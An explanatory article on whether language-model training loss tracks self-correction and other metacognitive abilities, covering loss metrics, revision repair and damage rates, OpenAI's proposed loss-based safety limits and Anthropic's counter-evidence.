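# Does training loss track self-correction and related abilities in language models?

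## What training loss measures and what counts as self-correction

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until those probabilities fit a very large collection of documents. The usual measure of fit is cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Users see self-correction much later, when the model reviews an answer it has given and fixes a mistake. Self-correction and judging how far to trust an answer are both metacognitive skills, meaning abilities directed at one's own thinking.

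Language models learn to predict text without explicit instruction to check their work. Researchers disagree about whether their self-checking improves anyway as training loss falls. The disagreement became more important in practice in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards.

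### From tokens to loss

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the usual way to build the vocabulary, which starts with every single character and repeatedly adds the most frequent adjacent pair as a new entry until the vocabulary reaches a target size. A frequent word ends up as one token, while an unusual surname may be split into four or five.

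At each position in a document, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The right answer is the token that actually comes next, so nobody has to label the data. To compute the loss, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each right answer and averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

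Suppose the model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, 1.15, is the loss. The token with probability 0.1 contributes half of the total, and the one with 0.8 about 5%. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 3.16. A model that divided its probability equally among about three tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. The loss is also called "log-perplexity", including in some company charts.

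A model can reach a very low loss on its training documents by memorising them. Serrano and colleagues note that its perplexity on those documents could then approach 1, the lowest possible value. Researchers therefore measure the loss on held-out text, which is kept out of training. People loosely call both figures "training loss", but comparisons of ability use the held-out loss.

Next-token training on a large corpus produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring ones. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as helping it access that knowledge. This is a reasonable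 first picture, though how much post-training adds beyond access is disputed.

### When two losses can be compared

The loss is an average per token, and different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The four tokens above have a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 1%. A second model could split the same passage into eight tokens and also give it a probability of 1%. It would predict the passage equally well, but its loss would be 0.58 and its perplexity 1.78, because the same total loss is averaged over twice as many tokens.

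The common remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. A byte is the unit in which computers store characters, and a passage has the same number of bytes whatever the tokenizer does to it:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss ÷ ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.69) only converts natural logarithms into bits. If the passage is 16 bytes long, both models score 0.42 bits per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies this conversion to a fixed set of 18,523 held-out documents, including Wikipedia, Reddit and source code.

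Bits per byte corrects for unequal token counts but still favors some tokenizers, as Schaeffer and Koyejo show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) calls the metric "tokenization-agnostic", and many researchers treat it that way. Schaeffer and Koyejo consider untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. These models have learned nothing, so they should all score the same. But a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte and more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Untrained models using two published tokenizers with 200,000 entries each differ by 0.88 bits per byte. A small gap in bits per byte between two models with different tokenizers is therefore weak evidence that one predicts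 better.

Losses measured on different texts cannot be converted to a common scale, so two losses are comparable only if they come from the same held-out text. Source code, novels and forum posts are not equally predictable, and a model does better on text that resembles its training data. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma that measures how well a model fits 546 separate domains, because a model that fits one kind of text well may not fit the others.

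### Kinds and parts of self-correction

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines self-correction as using a language model to refine a language model's responses during inference, possibly with outside tools or knowledge. Typically the model gives a first answer, gets feedback from itself or another source, and writes a refined answer.

In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its own answer with no outside signal that the answer is wrong. With external feedback, it gets a signal from a source such as a program that crashed, a search engine, a person or the answer key. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, re-examines an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024) that tested both conditions. GPT-4 began with 191 right answers out of 200 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. After one round of intrinsic self-correction,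 it had 183. With a procedure that consulted the answer key and left correct answers alone, it had 195. In that second condition, the answer key identified the errors. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cautions that gains with external feedback do not necessarily mean a model can recognise its own mistakes.

Kamoi and colleagues add the condition that the first answer must be the best the model can produce with the information it has when revising. If experimenters allow a search engine only at the revision stage, any improvement may come entirely from the search engine.

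Experimenters can also choose whose errors the model has to deal with. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tests models on both planted errors and their own. It calls the ability reflection, meaning that a model examines earlier reasoning, its own or another's, and adjusts what follows. To plant errors, the researchers generally had another model corrupt a correct chain of reasoning so that it led to a wrong answer. They then appended "Wait," and let the model under test continue. To test a model on its own errors, they ran it on the original questions, kept the ones it got wrong, and gave it back its failed reasoning with the same "Wait," appended.

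Planted errors are much easier to mass-produce. GSM8K yielded 9,070 items with planted errors, but only 140 with the model's own errors for a 7-billion-parameter model and 68 for a 32-billion one. Planted errors are also probably easier to overcome, because every own-error item is a question that all the tested versions of that size had failed, whereas the model might have solved a planted-error question unaided. Essential AI counts any correct final answer as reflection, "explicit" if the output acknowledges the mistake and "implicit" if it doesn't. A model that ignores the planted reasoning and solves the problem from scratch gets full credit, so these scores reflect both error-spotting and ordinary problem-solving ability.

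Correcting an answer involves detecting that something is wrong, locating the error and fixing it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested these parts separately on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and fixed 29.1%. A model can apparently fix an answer it would not have called wrong, presumably because asking it to check its work often amounts to asking it to redo the work. The detection figures need some care because Li gave the models only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

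Locating errors may be harder than correcting them. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) cites a finding by Tyen and colleagues that models can correct mistakes when told where the mistakes are. In Li's experiment, the hints about location were the models' own guesses. With those hints, the share of errors fixed roughly halved for GPT-3.5 and Claude and rose for DeepSeek, but only from five to eight out of 30.

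The other metacognitive skills are calibration, self-prediction and self-report. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Cross-entropy is itself a score for probabilities, so there are theoretical reasons to expect a connection between calibration and loss. Self-prediction is forecasting what the model itself would do in a situation it has not yet met. Self-report is describing its own behaviour accurately, including habits it acquired in training that nobody has described to it.

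### The arithmetic of revision

Revision can spoil a right answer as well as mend a wrong one. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Several groups have arrived at the same bookkeeping under different names, and it is exact:

net gain = repair rate × share wrong − damage rate × share right

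Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and then revise their answers, and both repair 20% of their wrong answers and damage 10% of their right ones. A model that starts with 40 right answers repairs 12, damages 4 and gains 8 points. A model that starts with 70 right repairs 6, damages 7 and loses 1 point. Both revise equally well, but the stronger model has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to lose. At these rates, revision lowers the score of any model that starts with more than two-thirds of its answers right, and one that starts with 95 right would lose 8.5 points.

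In Reitich's general form of the break-even point, the repair rate has to exceed the damage rate multiplied by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, even repairing every error cannot make up for a damage rate above 1 in 19.

This makes the raw gain misleading when comparing models with different losses. Models with lower loss usually get more questions right at the first attempt, so even if their skill at revising stayed the same, the raw gain would shrink and eventually turn negative. A chart of gain against loss would then seem to show self-correction getting worse as prediction improved.

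Real results show the effect. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tracked individual answers through revision for 29 models, and *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier done something similar. The table includes BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Model and test | Source | Right at start | Repair rate | Damage rate | Net change (points) |
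|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | +7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | −1.5 |

The two Llama 3.1 models repaired the same share of their errors, and the larger one damaged a much smaller share of its right answers, but only the larger one lost accuracy. The change in accuracy depends on the starting accuracy as well as on these two rates. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo looks like a worse reviser than Llama 3 8B, but if the two models swapped starting accuracies and kept their rates, GPT-4 Turbo would gain 4.7 points from 71.0% and Llama would lose 4.9 points from 93.6%.

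Reporting the two rates is better than reporting the gain, but the rates can also mislead. A strong model's remaining errors are likely to be the hard ones, so its repair rate may fall even though its skill has not. Essential AI partly addresses this by testing all versions of a model on questions that every version had failed. The rates also depend on the instruction. When Yang and colleagues replaced a neutral request with one that urged Llama 3 8B to look for faults, its repair rate on BoolQ rose from 29.8% to 62.3% and its damage rate from 14.0% to 45.4%. Reitich concludes that such rates describe a model together with a procedure and a set of tasks, and are not fixed properties of the model.

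The scoring program typically marks an output wrong if it can't find an answer in it, for example because the model ran out of space. If a second attempt merely states the answer in a form the program can find, it counts as a repair. Chen and colleagues separated this effect from changes in the answers themselves in 29 combinations of model and task. In the 12 where unreadable answers were common, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes in the answers. Some of the 381 repairs in Zhang's result for Llama 3.1 8B may be answers that the scoring missed the first time. The model's starting accuracy was 17.4%, which is oddly low given that Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for its predecessor on the same benchmark.

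### One question in three forms

The question "Does self-correction rise as loss falls?" can mean at least three things, and an experiment that answers one version may be of little help in answering the others.

One way to study whether loss tracks self-correction is to compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during a single training run. Later checkpoints normally have lower loss, and because the tokenizer and architecture stay the same, their losses on the same held-out text are directly comparable. Essential AI's study takes this approach with 40 checkpoints from OLMo-2, an open family of models. However, nearly everything else about a model also improves during a run. If later checkpoints recover from more errors, they may have become better at checking or just better at mathematics.

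One can also ask whether training loss tracks self-correction across different base models. These models vary in tokenizer, size and training data, so a fair comparison requires at least measuring loss in bits per byte on the same text. Two base models with equal loss might still differ in self-correction, for example because one was trained on more worked mathematics and the other on more news.

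Pretraining loss is a property of the base model, but users see the self-correction of the model after post-training, which can change a good deal. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that merges many benchmarks, to compare reasoning models whose parameters are public. With base-model perplexity held fixed, scores still rose over time, about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. The index measures general capability, so this result doesn't establish how loss relates to self-correction. But it does mean that loss can track ability closely within a training run and only loosely among finished models, since two companies can start from equally good base models and train them to check their work quite differently.

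## The view that lower loss brings higher capability

Pachocki argues for watching the loss because he thinks most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of text. If he is right, a better compressor is a more capable model, and self-correction should improve as loss falls, just as arithmetic and programming should.

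### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. A program can store each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and later use the same model to recover the text exactly. The four-token passage in the earlier example had a joint probability of 1%, so it would take about 6.6 bits, compared with 128 bits (16 bytes) as ordinary text. Lowering the loss is the same task as shrinking the file, which is why Pachocki treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent.

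On this view, a model can easily shrink the file by learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases. To shrink it further, the model has to learn about whatever produced the text. Only a reader who can do a sum can reliably predict its last line. A programmer's next edit after a failed test is much easier to guess for a reader who can see which line caused the failure. Training on such text therefore favours a model that acquires some of the skills of the people who wrote it.

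Those people also notice and fix mistakes. They post an answer and then add that they had the sign wrong, or submit faulty code and repair it the next day. Suppose a forum post states that 17 × 6 = 112. The words "wait, no" are more likely to follow a wrong answer than a right one, so a model that can tell the difference predicts them better. It also better predicts the 102 that the poster writes a few tokens later.

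But the writer may not notice the error. If they then add 10, the best prediction is 122, which is the wrong total. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting what the writer will do about an error, and often the writer does nothing. A model could therefore become good at detecting errors and still tend to continue them.

Visible corrections are also rare. Suppose one occurs every 10,000 tokens, and that spotting the error raises the probability of the next token from 5% to nearly 100%. That reduces the loss by about 3 at that token, but by only 0.0003 on average. A change that small would be hard to distinguish from the other improvements between two models. Defenders of the compression argument can reply that a model doesn't learn to spot errors only from explicit corrections, because whatever lets it recognise 112 as wrong also helps it predict every correct multiplication in the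 corpus. This is plausible for arithmetic, but less obvious for judging a long argument of one's own, which few documents require the reader to do.

### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the link between loss and ability in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). At the time, researchers called an ability "emergent" if large models had it and small ones didn't. Du and colleagues proposed using loss instead of model size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less.

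"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports results for three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Checkpoints from each model were tested on twelve benchmarks. When scores were plotted against loss, the three sizes fell on roughly the same curve. On four of the benchmarks, including GSM8K and the exam questions of MMLU, scores stayed near the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The pattern held when finer-grained scores replaced all-or-nothing marking, which critics had argued was the source of sudden jumps in ability.

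The 2.2 figure applies only to that text and tokenizer, and has no meaning on OpenAI's scale, where even GPT-3.5 is below 1. The benchmarks also didn't prompt the models to revise their answers. GSM8K comes closest to testing self-correction, because a model that makes an early mistake has to correct it to get the right answer, but the score doesn't separate corrected solutions from those that were right throughout.

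### OpenAI's loss series

Pachocki applied the same idea to OpenAI's leading models over four years. OpenAI measured its base models on a fixed held-out dataset from its internal code. Private code is useful as test material because copies are unlikely to appear in text collected from the web. The losses and abilities below come from a German summary, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). The middle column converts each loss into the probability that would produce it if the model gave every correct token the same probability.

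| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability per token | Ability Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable chain-of-thought, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
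| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further abilities that would change the field, of unknown kind |

The differences look small because loss is averaged per token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a gap of 0.23 adds up to 23, so the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the passage nearly ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks mainly because models soon reach the top of a benchmark, and researchers then have to write a harder one. Loss has remained the same measure for years and, in Pachocki's view, has been a reliable sign of new abilities. The main example is the recent progress in mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss near 0.76, solutions to long-standing open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research itself as early as 2027, and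 doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), Pachocki therefore proposes that developers adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a stated milestone. They would then set the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of chain-of-thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Developers would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

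Limiting loss limits capability only if capability can't rise much while loss stays the same. Ivanov's regression on open-weight models is relevant to that assumption, as is a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan grants, however, that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining.

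### What Pachocki concedes

Cornelißen notes that Pachocki himself raises several of the difficulties. Each company measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's figures can't be compared with those of Anthropic or Google. Loss also doesn't describe what a model can do, and is useful only to someone who already accepts that models gain new abilities when it falls.

Some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so the loss must have a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, a small improvement could correspond to a large leap in ability. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 in the loss on OpenAI's code looks the same on a chart wherever the floor is, but it would remove half of the loss that a model could still avoid if the floor were 0.60, and about a sixth if the floor were 0.30.

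For self-correction, the most serious concession is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what models can do without lowering the loss. This is because loss is measured by having the base model predict each next token of a fixed document immediately, without writing notes, trying an approach or going back over its work. Reasoning models usually catch their own mistakes during this kind of work, so the loss doesn't cover the setting in which users see most self-correction.

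Pachocki can still hold that the skill depends on the base model. The table implies this, since it lists chain-of-thought as becoming usable at a loss of around 0.91. That entry is the closest to self-correction, but it records only when a technique began to work well, and the series includes no repair or damage rates for any of the models.

### The break in early 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the figures within days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots 13 OpenAI models by date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving an internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the faster rate, a company with a loss of 0.76 would enter Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in about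 five months.

METR's range for the ratio is roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The slow period also combines one large drop in loss with a long plateau, and a single trend line averages the two. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08, which is more than three and a half years of progress at 0.022 a year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

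In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) suggests a fairly ordinary explanation for the break: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the research accumulated over that time then took effect all at once in a model known internally as Spud, around March 2026. Several larger training runs followed. If so, part of the steep stretch is catching up, and its slope is a poor guide to 2027. This is an outsider's reconstruction, which gw presents only as the hypothesis to beat.

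Anthropic's loss curve, which the company published on 4 December, gives gw some support. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. It thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. METR also warns against comparing the two series directly.

The shape of the curve may also come partly from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry, according to Mowshowitz, who doesn't give Ord's reasons. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. The measurement could affect the curve in at least two ways.

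GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o, and some readers suspect that OpenAI's figures don't correct for the change. If the newer tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Real progress after GPT-4 could then look like a plateau, which would exaggerate the break between the slow period and the later fall. The change wouldn't affect the later fall itself, as long as the later models share a tokenizer.

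The other involves the test material. A company that puts more code into its training mixture will lower its loss on code, whether or not the model improves at anything else. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the mixture among the things pretraining teams still have to work out. Ivanov's estimates for open-weight models are nearly the same for loss on code as for loss on web text, which is mildly reassuring but isn't direct evidence about OpenAI's training data.

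### Loss and the capability indices

If falling loss brings capability, a sevenfold acceleration should show up in measures of capability. Techkoll reports that so far neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break at the corresponding time. METR had thought there might be one, because base-model loss is probably at least somewhat connected to various aspects of intelligence.

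METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a possible explanation on 5 December, in a research note that they present as a hypothesis. METR's research notes get less review than its reports. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from producing many tokens before they answer. Both indices let models produce long outputs, so improvement in the second can raise scores even if the loss hardly changes. Under their hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved mostly by using their output better from 2023 to 2025, and more of the improvement came from prediction in 2026. The index could then rise steadily throughout.

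A weaker version of the view still seems reasonable, that lower loss raises capability when other things are equal, but much else changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Raschka found it fascinating how well loss in the same chart still correlates with perceived real-world performance. Both can be right, because almost any two quantities that improve over four years will correlate, even if the relationship holds less well during the plateau.

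Another problem is that Pachocki's table matches abilities to loss values after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's own forecast supports the point, since he expects important new abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which ones, and suspects that nobody is currently testing for them.

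This is a bigger problem for using loss as a warning system than for using it to summarize progress, because setting a safety limit requires some idea of what models can do beyond it. Du and colleagues did somewhat better, since once they had located their threshold, one could predict whether a new model with the same training recipe would do better than guessing on those four benchmarks. Nobody has published a comparable threshold for self-correction on OpenAI's scale, so a falling loss can't be used to predict when a model should be able to check its own work.

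### Controlled experiments

Company data can't show how a model would have turned out if a different training method had brought it to the same loss. Two studies from 2026 deliberately vary the training, using models small enough to train many times.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, asked what a developer should do when fresh text runs out. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples of one corpus, and stretched the samples either by repeating them or by having another model paraphrase the documents. They summarised the results in a formula for the loss L:

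L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens. The factor η is the value of a repeated or paraphrased token relative to a fresh one, where 1 means equally useful and 0 means useless. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results.

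With their fitted values, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion fresh tokens should reach a loss of 1.35 + 0.67 + 0.69, or 2.71. Another 12 billion fresh tokens would lower the loss to about 2.53, while repeating the original 12 billion would lower it by less. Different combinations of model size, fresh text and repeated text can therefore produce the same loss, so the researchers could check whether models with the same loss differed in what they could do.

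Qin and colleagues plotted downstream scores against the loss on held-out documents, in bits per byte, and the runs fell on a single curve regardless of model size or the method of stretching the data. One set of scores was the average accuracy on five tests of reading and common sense, including HellaSwag and SQuAD. The other covered tasks such as GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. Models this small almost always fail those tasks, so Qin and colleagues measured how well a model predicted the text of the correct answer.

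The accuracy result is more informative than the score for predicting the text of correct answers, which is itself a loss and so can be expected to move with the loss on other documents. All the models also shared an architecture and drew on the same corpus, so they lacked most of the differences found between one company's models and another's. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that loss carries most of the information about simple downstream ability. It doesn't test self-correction, because the models never get an answer back to revise.

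The fitted floor also bears on Pachocki's worry about how low the loss can go. Qin and colleagues estimate the floor, E, at 1.35, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6. Even after more than 250,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, they could not estimate the floor for their own corpus precisely. There is little reason to think anyone can estimate the floor for OpenAI's code from a dozen or so points.

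Qin and colleagues studied only pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also covers reinforcement learning, where the objection to loss is strongest. The researchers used chess because a program can check every move and they could control all the training data. Their models, of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first learned to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. The models then learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. Finally, they were trained on puzzles with reinforcement learning, earning a reward only if every move in the solution was right.

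Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted well how many puzzles a model would solve on its first try after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Over the range studied, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a roughly fixed number of points to the score, and this gain grew with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and took checkpoints after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with more pretraining again scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and they improved faster.

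This is probably the best available answer to the complaint that loss ignores post-training. Loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, but in this setting it predicts how large they will be. However, the prediction holds for a given amount of reinforcement learning, and companies use different amounts. Shen and colleagues also found that the best split of a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning changes as the budget grows. For a model of 20 million parameters, the share that went to reinforcement learning in the best runs rose from 5% to 32%. Past some point, lowering the loss further was no longer the most efficient way to improve play.

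Pretraining mattered more when the models had sixteen attempts at each puzzle and needed only one success. For the larger models, reinforcement learning barely changed that score and sometimes lowered it slightly, while additional pretraining could raise it. So a lower loss seems to widen the range of puzzles a model can solve at all, and reinforcement learning mostly makes it succeed more often on the first attempt. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning also led the model to play correct moves that it had almost never played before, but it reinforced some wrong moves too.

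The chess study comes closer to self-correction than the others, because a model that writes out several continuations and then picks one is at least comparing alternatives. But the score counts only the moves the model plays, so it doesn't show whether the model rejected a bad line or never considered it. A wrong move also ends the puzzle, so the model can't take it back. A direct test has to give models with different losses an error they can still recover from, as Essential AI did with checkpoints of OLMo-2.

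## The view that loss misses what later training adds

Because developers measure loss on the base model, two finished models can have the same loss even if one went through far more reinforcement learning. Kaplan makes this the main objection to Pachocki's proposal for common limits and supports it with figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Kaplan accepts much of the case for loss, including its value for forecasting. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), Kaplan also thinks loss reflects capability much better than the total computation used in training. Algorithms have improved so quickly that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California and New York use that figure as a threshold in their AI safety laws, so a law based on computation alone could fail to cover some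 of the most capable models.

The disagreement is over what a given loss implies about the finished model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's view that a model's loss shows roughly the least it can do, but not the most. The most it can do is what matters for a safety limit. Kaplan also objects that companies could get around a limit on loss by making their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, and that the limit would give them a reason to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning.

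### How a capability index is built

Kaplan compares finished models using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark would not work over several years, because early models all score near zero on a hard test and later models all score near 100% on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale.

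They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve then gives the expected score. In its simplest form, for a test on which guessing earns nothing, the curve is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 88%. Models at 160 and 170 should score 98% and almost 100%, which are so close that distinguishing the two models requires a harder benchmark.

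A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. The models don't all have to take the same tests, because a model that has taken both an old benchmark and a new one links the two. Ho and colleagues combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in this way.

Anthropic's version of the index uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, few results connect the internal and public data, so the two indices are not directly comparable.

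Ho and colleagues acknowledge that reducing a model to a single number oversimplifies it. Developers can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without improving it elsewhere, and scores depend on how evaluators run the model. Reasoning models, for example, do better when they can write more before answering.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

The table gives the losses and internal index scores from Kaplan's post, as 机器之心 reports them. As a partial check, the last column gives scores and uncertainty intervals from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

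| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 (no interval) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0 to 139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1 to 143.5) |

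GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, presumably because OpenAI built them on the same base model or close relatives of it, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 and scores 12 points lower. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Epoch's scores are all within about two points of Anthropic's. Because the two indices share much of their data on older models, their agreement shows that Anthropic's additions haven't distorted the comparison, but doesn't independently confirm it. The intervals for GPT-4o and o1 are well apart, as are those for GPT-4.5 and o3. The evidence from the Claude models is weaker, because the difference between 3.5 and 3.6 is smaller than the uncertainty and the intervals for 3.6 and 3.7 overlap slightly.

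Reinforcement learning may not account for all of these gaps. Epoch let Claude 3.7 Sonnet use up to 64,000 tokens for thinking, and ran o1 and o3 on their "high" setting. A reasoning model's score therefore reflects both what it learned after pretraining and how much it could write during the test. These two effects are hard to separate because models learn to use the extra tokens well largely through reinforcement learning.

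The table also contains some support for Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both conventional models, without the long reasoning of o1 and o3. Between them, a fall of 0.028 in loss accompanied a gain of 10 points. If that rate held generally, matching the gain from GPT-4o to o1 through lower loss alone would take a fall of about 0.043. That is two years of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026, but OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o. A rate based on two models is very rough, but it suggests that lower loss did help and that reasoning training helped more over that period.

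Anthropic's figures for 2026 show another pattern, in which models with lower loss usually score higher. Fable 5, from June, had a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, while an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven models between June and November. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the remaining pair, an internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower.

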